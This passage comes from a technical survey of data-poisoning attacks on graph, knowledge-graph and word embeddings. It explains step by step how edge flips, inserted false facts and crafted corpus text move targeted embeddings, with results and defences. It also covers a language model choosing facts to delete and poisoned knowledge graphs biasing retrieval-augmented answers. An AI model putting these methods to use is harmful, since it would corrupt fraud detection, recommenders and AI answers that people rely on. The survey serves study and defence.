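The effect on a targeted node is much stronger than the general damage, and it takes only a handful of flips per target. That handful is still large relative to the target's own links. A paper with four citation links gets seven flips, enough to replace most of its neighbourhood, so even random flips can have a large effect. The targeted attack also needs some labels and a stand-in for the victim's classifier. Only the general attack, which is weaker, works without labels.

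For link prediction, the attacker could change any edge except those between the target pairs. Flipping about 12.5% of Cora's edges lowered average precision by almost 10%, where average precision measures how well a ranking puts real links above false ones. Removing edges worked better than adding them.

### Following the gradient to a link

Sun and colleagues used the same matrix but found a way to follow the gradient of two nodes' similarity with respect to the edges. They treated every possible edge as a weight between 0 and 1, so that it could change by a small amount, and applied the chain rule. If the context vectors stay fixed, each node's vector is the solution of a least-squares problem, and a standard formula gives its derivative with respect to a cell of the matrix. Differentiating the matrix formula, with the degrees held constant, gives the derivative of that cell with respect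 to an edge weight.

The attack repeatedly adjusts the edge weights slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, keeping them between 0 and 1. It then adds the missing edges with weights closest to 1, or deletes the existing edges with weights closest to 0. Sun and colleagues applied it to DeepWalk and to LINE, an embedding method that learns from edges and shared neighbours without using random walks.

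In one set of tests the attacker wanted to spoil link prediction on a whole set of test pairs, without changing those pairs directly. These are the average precision scores on Cora after 300 changes:

| Embedding | Clean graph | 300 random edges added | 300 chosen edges added | 300 chosen edges deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.861 |

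Half of the test pairs were real links, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. DeepWalk's link predictions were no longer useful. Adding 25 edges had already lowered its score to 0.832. On Citeseer, adding 300 edges, equal to about 8% of the graph's edges, lowered DeepWalk's score from 0.940 to 0.433, which is worse than guessing.

These losses are far larger than the 10% that Bojchevski and Günnemann measured for link prediction, and here adding edges did more harm than deleting them. The experiments differ in the number of dimensions, the test pairs and the way the attack picks edges, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Sun and colleagues also gave their attacker the exact pairs on which they would measure the damage, although they call this an attack on overall performance. An attacker who doesn't know which links a recommendation system will need to predict should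 expect to do less damage.

They also tried to make a single pair of nodes, i and j, look more similar. The attack tended to connect i to j's neighbours and j to i's neighbours. If it could not change edges at either node, it connected their neighbours with each other. Both patterns exploit second-order proximity. When the attacker could add edges at the two nodes, a simple rule did about as well as the optimisation. The rule connects the target pair to the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank, a score that favours nodes that random walks from a chosen starting point often reach. Raising one similarity score may therefore require very little expertise.

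A case study used a coauthorship graph of 1,000 researchers, half from computer security and half from machine learning and data mining. By deleting edges elsewhere in the graph, the attack lowered the similarity between two Stanford professors in different fields from 0.67 to 0.37. Two of the deleted edges lay on the shortest path between them. When the attack added edges to worsen link prediction overall, 39 of the first 40 connected researchers in different fields.

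### An attack that uses labels

*VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) again uses node labels to choose which edges to change. Random-walk embeddings work well for classification when connected nodes tend to have the same label, a property called homophily. For each node, the attack computes the share of neighbours that have the same label as the node, then looks for the edge flips that reduce these shares the most across the graph. It never computes an embedding. In practice, it connects nodes with different labels and cuts edges between nodes with the same label.

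With 1,000 flips on PolBlogs, again about 6% of the edges, the attack lowered the F1 score of skip-gram DeepWalk from 0.95 to 0.81. On Cora, where 1,000 flips are about 12.5% of the edges, Gupta and Chakraborty compared the attack with Bojchevski and Günnemann's label-free attack. The table gives the F1 scores for skip-gram DeepWalk.

| Attack on Cora | Edges added | Edges removed | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
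| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random flips | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Label-free attack | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Attack with labels | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Labels greatly improved the choice of edges to add. The label-free attack was slightly better at choosing edges to remove, and this also held for node2vec and LINE. The edges it added did even less harm than random ones. A random edge in a graph with seven classes usually joins nodes of different classes, which makes classification harder, while the label-free attack chooses edges for their effect on the loss. This supports the doubt about using training loss to measure damage.

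Few attackers would know every label, so Gupta and Chakraborty tested a version of their attack that is given 10% of the labels and predicts the rest from DeepWalk vectors of the clean graph. In one place they describe its results as comparable to those with all the labels, and in another as similar to those of earlier attacks. On one family of artificial graphs, every attack they tried improved link prediction from skip-gram DeepWalk vectors instead of worsening it, by between 1% and 13%.

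### What the attacker must know and control

These experiments assume an attacker who sees the whole graph and, in most cases, can flip any edge in it. The transfer results show that the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the victim uses, but the attacker in those tests still had the complete graph. Sun and colleagues likewise found that edges chosen to attack DeepWalk also harmed other embeddings, though a graph autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct the edges, was harmed less.

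Bojchevski and Günnemann also tested an attacker with limited access. They protected a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes and discarded every edge flip that involved one of them. The attack did less damage as more nodes were protected, but it still harmed the embedding at 50% and always beat the simple methods.

That attacker was still powerful, because even with half the nodes off limits, it could change about a quarter of all pairs, including existing edges between strangers. A spammer with a few hundred fake accounts on a social network controls only a tiny fraction of the nodes, but can often follow any public account, which the test ruled out for accounts that were off limits. The experiment shows that the attack doesn't depend on a few perfectly placed edges, but not how much damage a small group of fake accounts could do.

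The graphs were small as well. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, an independent study by Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), covered nine embedding methods and 14 simple attacks, but its largest graph had only 4,039 nodes, the same as in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Most of its comparisons let the attacker change 20% of the edges. The attacks harmed node classification more than reconstruction of the original edges from the vectors, and the most harmful attacks on average chose edges by the degrees or labels of their nodes. The results confirm that the weakness extends well beyond DeepWalk, but few attackers could change so many edges.

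Six percent of the edges is about 1,000 links on PolBlogs and 60 million in a network with a billion edges. Damaging an entire large embedding this way looks impractical for anyone who has to create the edges one account at a time. Targeted attacks scale better because the number of edges the attacker may change depends on how many edges the target has, not on the size of the graph. The danger is therefore greater for individual nodes and links than for the embedding as a whole, though none of these four papers tested a targeted attack on a graph with millions of nodes.

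Random deletion provides a baseline for judging how much the choice of edges matters. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted half the edges in four graphs. Classification accuracy fell by an average of 9.63 points for DeepWalk and 9.84 for node2vec. The attack on Citeseer caused similar losses by removing 13.6% of the edges, although the two studies prepared their data differently. Many graph neural networks lost much less accuracy in the random test. They also use the text attached to each node, which doesn't change when edges are deleted.

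### Cleaning the graph before training

Obvious signs such as node degree and edge centrality don't give a defender much help to find the attacker's edges and remove them before training. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the edges their attacks selected with the rest and found no clear difference in either measure, as did Gupta and Chakraborty.

The coauthor study suggests that edges between communities are more suspicious. But about 3.6% of the genuine edges in that network also crossed between fields, and Sun and colleagues made the two professors look less similar by cutting some of them. A filter that removes every such edge would make some of the same deletions as the attacker.

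Low-rank cleaning, a subtler approach, applies SVD to the adjacency matrix, keeps the r strongest patterns and discards the rest, in the hope that the attacker's edges mostly affect the weak ones. Researchers have tested it mainly on graph neural networks. *GARNET* (2022) builds a new graph from a reduced-rank version of the old one, and in its examples this removes hostile edges between nodes with different labels. Alchihabi and En (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, start from a low-rank estimate and refine it while they train the network. They proposed a new method because, in their view, existing defences either failed against sophisticated attacks or took too long.

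How well the basic version works depends heavily on the attack. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) compares a plain GCN with one trained after low-rank cleaning, using PolBlogs:

| Attack | Plain GCN, accuracy (%) | With low-rank cleaning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.71 | 94.68 |
| Nettack | 92.59 | 95.37 |
| Metattack | 63.09 | 81.28 |
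| MINMAX | 70.14 | 62.47 |

Cleaning recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to Metattack but worsened the damage from MINMAX. The same paper's new defence scored 82.72 against Metattack and 94.17 against MINMAX, though these results come from its own developers. In tests on Cora, *PEANUT* (2026) found that low-rank cleaning failed to remove its attack's changes, and that keeping very few patterns hurt performance even more. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) argues more broadly that graph-cleaning methods can't handle several types of attack.

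Low-rank cleaning also may not help DeepWalk much, because DeepWalk already discards the weak patterns in its own matrix, and Bojchevski and Günnemann account for this in how their attack selects edges. The cleaned matrix can also contain fractions and negative numbers, so a developer would have to turn it back into a graph before taking random walks on it.

Other defences compare the content of connected nodes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) embeds the text of each node with a language model and removes edges between nodes whose embeddings have a low cosine similarity. A GCN trained on the cleaned graph was significantly more accurate than an undefended one on two datasets, and sometimes more accurate than one trained on the graph before it was poisoned. This defence can't protect a network for which only the edges are known, and it depends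 on a second embedding.

An attacker who knows the defence can look for edges that will survive it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) therefore adapted attacks to individual defences, including low-rank cleaning. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which proposes another way to clean graphs, also considers an attacker with full details of the defender's model. A good score against an attack designed before the defence existed is weak evidence that the defence will withstand such an attacker. A certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction, would avoid this problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) aims to provide such certificates for graph neural networks.

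## Corrupting knowledge graph embeddings with false facts, from 2019

A knowledge graph stores facts of the form subject, relation, object, such as (James Cameron, directed, Titanic). Its nodes are called entities, and its edges can represent many kinds of relation, whereas every edge in a plain graph means the same thing. Members of the public write some of the facts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, point out that Freebase, a large knowledge graph, took some of its data from wiki pages written by users.

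The attacks on DeepWalk don't carry over directly, because they depend on a matrix that many knowledge graph embeddings do not factorise. An attacker also has many more possible changes to choose from. On a standard test graph with 14,505 entities and 237 relations, an attacker could add over 3 million different facts about a single entity.

### Scoring and ranking facts

TransE, a widely used method, gives every entity and every relation a vector. It trains them so that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands close to the object's vector. The score of a fact is

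score(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

A perfect fit scores 0 and worse fits score lower. The program makes false facts by replacing the subject or object of a real fact with another entity, and during training the real facts have to score higher than the false ones.

Suppose Karl's vector is (0.2, 0.5) and the vector for "affiliated with" is (0.6, 0.1), so their sum is (0.8, 0.6). To predict whom Karl is affiliated with, the program scores every entity as a possible object. The last column shows the scores after an attacker has moved Karl's vector to (−0.2, 0.2).

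| Candidate | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Joe | (0.8, 0.7) | −0.10 | −0.57 |
| Ann | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| Bob | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.64 | −0.14 |

Joe drops from first place to second, although his own vector has not moved.

This task is link prediction, and researchers usually measure performance on it by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Joe's reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. The ranking leaves out other answers that are already in the graph, since they are not mistakes.

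DistMult, another common method, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) and (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) always get the same score, which an attacker can exploit.

### Direct and indirect changes

Zhang and colleagues wanted to make a chosen fact look less plausible. They moved the vectors of entities rather than relations, because a relation appears in so many facts that a few changes hardly affect its vector. Freebase, for example, had more than 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

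The attacker needs the vectors trained on the clean graph to calculate the shift in an entity's vector that lowers the target's score fastest. The attacker then deletes facts that fit the old vector well and the shifted vector badly, or adds facts for which the opposite holds.

These direct changes all involve an entity in the target fact, so someone checking that fact might notice them. An indirect attack changes facts about a neighbouring entity and relies on retraining to pass some of the movement in that entity's embedding on to the target. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on 100 facts each from FB15k, a graph taken from Freebase, and WN18, a graph taken from the dictionary database WordNet. The table gives TransE's MRR on WN18, which was 0.39 before the attacks.

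| Attack on WN18 | Changes per target | MRR, random changes | MRR, chosen changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Direct addition | 6 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Indirect deletion | 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Indirect addition | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Deleting one well-chosen fact did far more harm than adding 20 facts one step away from the target. Zhang and colleagues explain that only a small part of an indirect change reaches the target. The evidence that the indirect attacks work is also weak, since random indirect deletions raised the MRR by 0.05, a larger change than the 0.04 drop from the chosen ones.

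FB15k was harder to damage. Four direct deletions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.26 to 0.19, and eight direct additions lowered it to 0.24, no more than random additions did. Entities in FB15k appear in more facts on average, so each fact matters less.

### Karl, Bob and a bank account

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, attack a target prediction by raising the rank of a competing answer. In their example, a bank's fraud detection system correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster. The attacker wants the system to rank Bob, who is not under suspicion, above Joe. Adding the fact that Karl is affiliated with Bob would not help, because the usual evaluation leaves known facts out of the ranking. The attacker instead adds other facts from which the embedding model will infer that Karl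 is affiliated with Bob.

There are three ways to do this:

- Symmetry: add (Bob, affiliated with, Karl). If the embedding treats the relation as working in both directions, the reverse fact becomes more plausible.
- Inversion: add a fact from Bob to Karl with the opposite relation, as "is owned by" is the opposite of "owns".
- Composition: add two facts that link Karl to Bob through a third entity, such as a bank account.

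The attacker finds suitable relations by doing arithmetic on the trained vectors. In TransE, two relations are opposites if their vectors add up to roughly zero, and two relations compose into a third if their vectors add up to roughly the third.

In the tests, the attacker knew the model fully, could only add facts, and could promote one rival for each of the two entities in a target fact. Bhardwaj and colleagues used WN18RR and FB15k-237, later versions of the same two graphs that leave out the inverse relations that made many test facts too easy to predict. They attacked every test fact that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which came to between 1,195 and 5,359 facts depending on the model and graph. For DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attack could therefore add as many as 2,630 facts, about 3% of the training data.

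Attacks based on symmetry worked best throughout. They lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 on WN18RR and from 0.61 to 0.46 on FB15k-237. TransE's MRR fell from 0.36 to 0.24 on WN18RR and from 0.63 to 0.53 on FB15k-237. On WN18RR, random facts about the same entities lowered DistMult only to 0.86 but lowered TransE to 0.28, so most of TransE's loss there did not depend on choosing the false facts carefully.

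Composition, the method in the bank account example, was much less effective. At best it lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.85 on WN18RR, and it raised TransE's from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The added patterns apparently helped TransE predict all facts better, including the targets. Inversion was also weak, probably because these graphs have no inverse relations to exploit. On the original WN18, which has them, inversion was the strongest attack against ComplEx, a relative of DistMult.

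### One edit per target

A second paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), looks for the training fact that contributes most to a prediction. The attacker again knows the model and its vectors but may add or delete only one fact per target.

Influence functions, which Brunet and colleagues used on news articles, are one way to find the most influential training fact. A simpler way is to compare facts by cosine similarity. For DistMult, the attack multiplies each fact's three vectors entry by entry and picks the training fact whose product vector is most similar to the target's. This worked about as well as influence functions and was much faster. To add a fact instead, the attack copies the most influential one and replaces one of its entities with the least similar entity in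 the graph.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose 100 targets that the clean model ranked first, so the MRR started at 1.00. These are the results for DistMult, using the best of their methods in each case:

| Change | WN18RR, random | WN18RR, chosen | FB15k-237, random | FB15k-237, chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One deletion | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One addition | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

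The random changes in the table involve an entity in the target, but on FB15k-237, even 100 random deletions from anywhere in the graph lowered the MRR to 0.68. Removing 100 of 272,115 facts could hardly cause that drop. The MRR probably fell because the targets were selected for ranking first in one training run, and some rank lower when the model is trained again. The chosen changes should therefore be compared with random ones, and by that standard additions to FB15k-237 had very little effect.

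The average entity appears in about four training facts in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15k-237. Removing one fact breaks a prediction that rests on only one or two, but not one that rests on dozens, so obscure people and products in a large knowledge graph are probably more exposed than famous ones.

An attacker can find the crucial fact without the victim's vectors. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, gave a language model a shortlist of nearby facts and asked it to choose one to delete. On WN18RR, this lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.21 and that of ConvE, a neural network method, to 0.14. With random deletions, the scores were 0.88 and 0.86. In one case, the target was the fact that "feverish" is related in form to "pyrexia", and the language model chose to delete the same fact in reverse. An older attack that uses logic rules instead of the victim's vectors lowered DistMult's MRR to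 0.29. These attacks transfer between embedding methods because they exploit redundancy in the graph.

The language model did much less damage in the other tests against DistMult. Its deletions on FB15k-237 left the MRR at 0.65, compared with 0.66 for random deletions, and its additions on WN18RR left it at 0.92. It was more effective against TransE on FB15k-237, where its additions lowered the MRR to 0.65, compared with 0.74 for random additions and for two older methods. Overall, additions did less harm than deletions, but outsiders can seldom delete facts.

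### Damaging the whole embedding

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, assumed an attacker who can see the graph but doesn't know the embedding method or which facts the embeddings will have to predict. Their attack first learns logic rules from the graph, such as the rule that a person born in a city was also born in the country where the city lies. It then deletes facts that the most reliable rules imply. It also corrupts unreliable rules and adds the false facts that follow from them. For example, a corrupted rule might be that people were born in the country where they studied.

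In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues changed 10% of the training facts, about 8,700 in WN18RR and 27,200 in FB15k-237, and measured how often the right answer appeared in the top ten. For DistMult on WN18RR, deleting chosen facts lowered this rate from 52.9% to 44.9%, but deleting random facts also lowered it, to 48.3%. On FB15k-237, chosen deletions lowered it from 40.4% to 37.5%, and random ones to 38.5%.

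The largest losses were in methods that, like the attack, use logic rules. RNNLogic fell from 52.5% to 36.3% on WN18RR after deletions, and NCRL from 60.9% to 43.7% after additions. NCRL also supplied the attack's rules, so its loss came from an attack built with its own method.

Zhao and colleagues also adapted the cosine attack to this setting by having it target random training facts. On WN18RR, it did less overall harm than random deletion for six of the seven embedding methods. This suggests that the damage from a targeted deletion mostly stays near its target. As with plain graphs, corrupting one prediction is easier than corrupting the whole embedding.

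### Recommenders and question-answering systems

All these studies measure the attack's effect on link prediction with the poisoned embedding itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that manipulated product vectors would bias recommendations, but did not test a recommender. According to *RAG Safety* (2025), most earlier work on poisoned knowledge graphs focused on embeddings, and the results of that work only suggest that recommenders and question-answering systems may suffer too.

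Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained question-answering systems and recommenders with a clean knowledge graph, froze them, and then altered every fact in the graph. They did this to learn whether the systems really used the facts, not to cause as much harm as possible.

The table shows accuracy for MHGRN, a question-answering system, on two sets of questions. For RippleNet, a recommender, it shows the percent chance that an item the user chose scores higher than one the user didn't choose.

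| System and data | No graph | Clean graph | Relations replaced | Objects replaced | Nearly all facts deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 53.4 | 57.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 62.0 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| RippleNet, Last.FM | 50.8 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| RippleNet, MovieLens-20M | 91.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 |

On CommonsenseQA, false facts eliminated the benefit of the graph. On OpenBookQA, MHGRN kept almost all its accuracy with only ten facts left, so it can't have been relying on the graph's facts. False relations did not affect the recommender RippleNet, but its performance fell when the links themselves changed. The performance of a second recommender, KGCN, barely fell when the objects changed.

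Raman and colleagues also replaced the entity and relation vectors in MHGRN with random ones. Accuracy fell by about three points on each dataset, to 54.0% on CommonsenseQA and 64.9% on OpenBookQA. Since the question-answering system also reads the question with a text encoder, even useless graph vectors do limited harm on average.

Raman and colleagues did not test attacks meant to promote one product or change one answer, where the attacker would not care about average performance. They also did not retrain an embedding on false facts. A direct test would poison the graph, retrain the embedding, pass the vectors to a separate recommender and count how often the attacker's product appears. None of the attack papers from Zhang and colleagues to Li and colleagues did this, and such experiments appear to be rare. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) poisons KGCN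 through fake user profiles. It uses the knowledge graph to help the attacker choose items and adds no false facts to it.

More recent work often bypasses embeddings of this kind. In graph-based retrieval, a program builds a knowledge graph from documents, and a language model uses the graph to answer questions. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes how rewriting a few passages puts false claims into the graph and its summaries, which then bias the answers. *RAG Safety* reports that inserting false facts directly into a knowledge graph also makes a language model's answers worse. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) deals with AI agents that reason from corrupted knowledge graphs. Damage can spread widely in such systems through false statements rather than displaced vectors.

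### Defences

None of the five attack papers tested a defence. In both their papers, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest training on deliberately corrupted examples, or combining several models trained on different subsets of the facts so that a few false facts influence only some of the models. The second idea has a drawback in a sparse graph, because some of the models would also miss the one genuine fact that a correct prediction depends on.

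The choice of embedding method may give some protection. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, two methods based on graph neural networks lost less than one percentage point when the attack added false facts to WN18RR, but they lost between 7 and 9.5 points when it deleted facts.

Direct changes did the most harm in these attacks, so an investigator looking for tampering would cover the most dangerous additions by checking the facts about both entities in an important prediction. Many facts added by the symmetry attack should be easy to spot, since reversing "born in" makes a city the subject and a person the object. Reversing a relation between two people, as in Karl's case, creates no such mismatch. Finding deletions requires a record of earlier versions, because the deleted facts are missing from the finished graph.

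## Moving a word by adding text to the corpus, 2020

An attacker who wants to move a word in a text embedding can often add sentences to the training text, instead of flipping edges or deleting facts as in a graph. Here too, the effect appears only after retraining, which takes too long to repeat for every change the attacker considers. Schuster and colleagues needed about four hours on 12 processor cores to count the co-occurrences in Wikipedia and train one embedding, and their attack involves thousands of small choices for every word moved.

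The graph methods did not solve this problem. Following a gradient through the matrix requires factorising it again at every step. Bojchevski and Günnemann's eigenvalue shortcut avoids this, but Schuster and colleagues still judged it too slow for vocabularies of millions of words. The shortcut is also designed for changes to single edges, whereas adding one sentence changes the counts of many word pairs at once.

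Theorists had already derived formulas that estimate the dot product of two words' vectors from the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, minus a correction for how common each word is. Some supported their formulas by showing that the two quantities correlate in ordinary text, but an attacker needs to know how the distance between vectors will change at counts that ordinary text would never produce. The formulas also left out second-order proximity, so they could not account for pairs such as "horrible" and "terrible".

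### A stand-in for cosine similarity

Schuster and colleagues looked for an expression that they could compute from the counts with simple arithmetic, and that would rise and fall with the cosine similarity of the trained vectors. They start from a matrix M with the entries

M(u, v) = max(log C(u, v) − B(u) − B(v), 0)

C(u, v) is the co-occurrence count of the words u and v, and B(u) is a penalty that grows with how common u is. They tried two versions of the penalty. One is the adjustable number that GloVe learns for each word, which the attacker can copy from a GloVe model of their own. The other produces the matrix from Levy and Goldberg's theory of skip-gram, with zeros in place of negative values:

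M(u, v) = max(log [C(u, v) · Z / (k · R(u) · R(v))], 0)

R(u) is the sum of u's row of counts, Z is the total of all counts, and k is the number of fake pairs per real pair.

Suppose two words have a co-occurrence count of 20, their row sums are 1,000 and 2,000, the total is 1,000,000 and k is 5. The fraction is then 20,000,000/10,000,000 = 2, and the entry is log 2 = 0.69. Adding 20 co-occurrences doubles the count but also raises the row sums to 1,020 and 2,020, so the entry rises to about 1.36.

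The first-order part of the stand-in scales this entry to a value between 0 and 1:

sim₁(u, v) = M(u, v) / N(u, v)

N is the geometric mean of two values: what the entry would be if all of u's co-occurrences were with v, and what it would be if all of v's were with u. In the example, these are log 100 = 4.61 and log 200 = 5.30, so N is 4.94. The 20 extra co-occurrences raise sim₁ from 0.14 to 0.28.

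The second-order part compares the two words' whole rows:

sim₂(u, v) = cos(Mᵤ, Mᵥ)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three context words, and one word has the row (3, 1, 0) while another has (0, 0, 2). They share no contexts, so sim₂ is 0. If an attacker adds text that places the second word near the first context word until the second word's row is (2, 0, 2), sim₂ rises to 0.67, even though the two words still never appear near each other.

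The combined expression is the average of the two parts:

sim₁₊₂(u, v) = (sim₁(u, v) + sim₂(u, v)) / 2

Equal weights suit GloVe, whose vectors mix both kinds of proximity. Against skip-gram, sim₂ alone worked better.

### Rank and proximity objectives

The attacker chooses a source word to move and then one of two goals. With a proximity objective, the attacker names positive words that the source should approach and, if desired, negative words that it should leave behind. The attack then tries to make

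J = (sum of similarities to positive words − sum of similarities to negative words) / (number of positive and negative words)

as large as possible within a budget. With a rank objective, the attacker wants the source to be among the r nearest neighbours of a target word, and the attack looks for the smallest addition that achieves this.

The added text consists of sequences of at most 11 words. Schuster and colleagues measure its size by the number of sequences or the number of times the most frequent word appears in them, whichever is larger. A budget of 1,250 therefore allows at most 13,750 words, or less than one for every 100,000 of the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia on which Levy and Goldberg tested their theory.

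In both objectives, the stand-in replaces the real cosine similarity. For a rank objective, the attack also has to estimate the stand-in value needed to reach place r. It takes the highest value among the words around that place, rather than relying only on the word now at r, because neighbour lists change between training runs and sometimes include rare words with little connection to the target. It then adds a safety margin. A wider margin requires more text but makes failure less likely.

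### Greedy search over counts

The attack can't simply follow the gradient of J, because most entries in a word's row are zero and small changes leave them at zero. With the row sums in the example, the entry stays at zero until the count passes 10. Raising the count from 4 to 5 has no effect, so the gradient doesn't show that raising it to 15 would help. Starting from higher counts doesn't solve this, since the limit on added text soon pushes most of them back down. Gradient steps can also be arbitrarily small, but each appearance of one word near another adds an amount fixed by the distance between them.

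Schuster and colleagues used a greedy search instead. Starting with no changes, it tries every word in the vocabulary as a new neighbour for the source word at each step, with 30 increases in the count, from 0.2 to 6. It picks the word and increase that add most to J relative to the amount of text required, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or uses up the budget. The larger increases allow the search to find gains beyond the flat stretch.

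Recalculating J for every candidate would take too long, so the program keeps running totals of the row sums, the lengths of the rows and their dot products. Each candidate then needs only a few operations. A graphics processor evaluates the candidates in parallel. With a budget of 1,250, the search took an average of 3.5 minutes per pair of words.

A greedy search may miss a better combination of changes. For submodular objectives, which have strictly diminishing returns, it is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. J is not submodular, because where an entry is zero, the first few co-occurrences bring no gain but later ones do. However, almost all the candidates that were already useful became less useful or stayed the same from one step to the next, so Schuster and colleagues expected the greedy method to do well.

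### From counts to word sequences

The search produces a list of desired counts, and the attack then generates text that yields them. To raise the count between the source and target words, it adds two-word sequences made up of only those words. To raise the other counts, it builds 11-word sequences with the source in the middle and five context words on each side. Context words closer to the source add more to the count, so the program puts each one at the distance that best matches the increase still needed.

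Longer sequences use the budget more efficiently. With GloVe's weights, the five words on each side of the source add 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 4.6 to its row of counts, while a two-word sequence adds 1. These sequences are ungrammatical, which a filter could look for, but Schuster and colleagues also wrote more natural versions.

Putting ten context words in one sequence also brings them near each other, which the search does not account for. This effect was small in a check on the second-order attack. The total count changed by less than 1% for 99% of the added context words, and the similarities the attacker had planned correlated above 0.99 with those calculated from the enlarged corpus.

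The victim then trains an embedding on the enlarged corpus in the usual way. The attacker takes no part in the training and does not need to know which programs will use the vectors.

### Results for 100 word pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on the full text of Wikipedia from January 2018, with a vocabulary limited to 400,000 words. They drew 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words and tried to move the first word of each pair, the source, close to the second, the target. They added the text for all the pairs, trained a new embedding, and checked where each source ranked among its target's neighbours. None of the sources had been in the top ten before the attack.

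| Embedding | Budget per pair | Median rank before | Median rank after | Sources in top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| Skip-gram | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| Skip-gram | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| CBOW | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| CBOW | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

The GloVe vectors in the table have 100 dimensions. With 300 dimensions, the median rank after the attack was 1, and 87 sources reached the top ten. CBOW, word2vec's other training method, predicts a word from its neighbours. Here it used hierarchical softmax. No one had shown that this form of training factorises a matrix, so the attack also works on a method that its theory doesn't cover.

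The choice of stand-in made little difference against GloVe and a great deal against skip-gram. These results are for a budget of 1,250, with GloVe's penalties in the matrix:

| Stand-in | GloVe, median rank | GloVe, top ten | Skip-gram, median rank | Skip-gram, top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| sim₁ | 3 | 61 | 1,079 | 7 |
| sim₂ | 4 | 63 | 37 | 35 |
| sim₁₊₂ | 2 | 72 | 69 | 30 |

An attack that uses only sim₁ repeats the source and target side by side 1,250 times. It requires no search or mathematics, yet it worked almost as well against GloVe as the full method. Repetition was much less effective against skip-gram, where the attacker had to imitate the target's usual contexts. This second-order attack does not require pairing the two words, so a defender who searches the corpus for suspicious pairs may find nothing.

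The skip-gram results support the warning about correlation, because the expression that better described the clean embedding gave the attacker less control over it. In ordinary text, sim₂ matched skip-gram vectors better with Levy and Goldberg's matrix (a correlation of 0.47) than with GloVe's penalties (0.29). But attacks planned with the matrix reached a median rank of 226, which is worse than the 37 reached with GloVe's penalties.

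The test included no comparison with random added text, though random text could hardly lift a particular word from place 192,073 to place 2. Common words take more added text to move than rare or newly invented ones, because the added text has to outweigh many genuine occurrences.

Deleting text barely helped the attacker, unlike deleting facts from a knowledge graph. Schuster and colleagues tested three word pairs, including "war" and "peace", and letting the attacker remove co-occurrences changed the combined stand-in by at most 0.003. In a sample of common words, only about 1% of the possible co-occurrences appeared. An attacker creating a new similarity therefore has many counts to raise and few to lower, which probably explains why additions are enough.

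### An attacker with a sample or the wrong algorithm

The attacker may not have the victim's exact corpus. In another test, the victim trained on all of Wikipedia, while the attacker had a random 10% of its articles. The attacker planned the attack with a tenth of the budget and multiplied the resulting counts by ten.

| Attacker's embedding | Victim's embedding | Stand-in | Median rank | Top ten |
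|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GloVe | GloVe | sim₁₊₂ | 2 | 79 |
| GloVe, other settings | GloVe | sim₁₊₂ | 2 | 75 |
| GloVe | GloVe | sim₂ | 7 | 57 |
| Skip-gram | GloVe | sim₂ | 110 | 11 |
| GloVe | Skip-gram | sim₂ | 152 | 19 |

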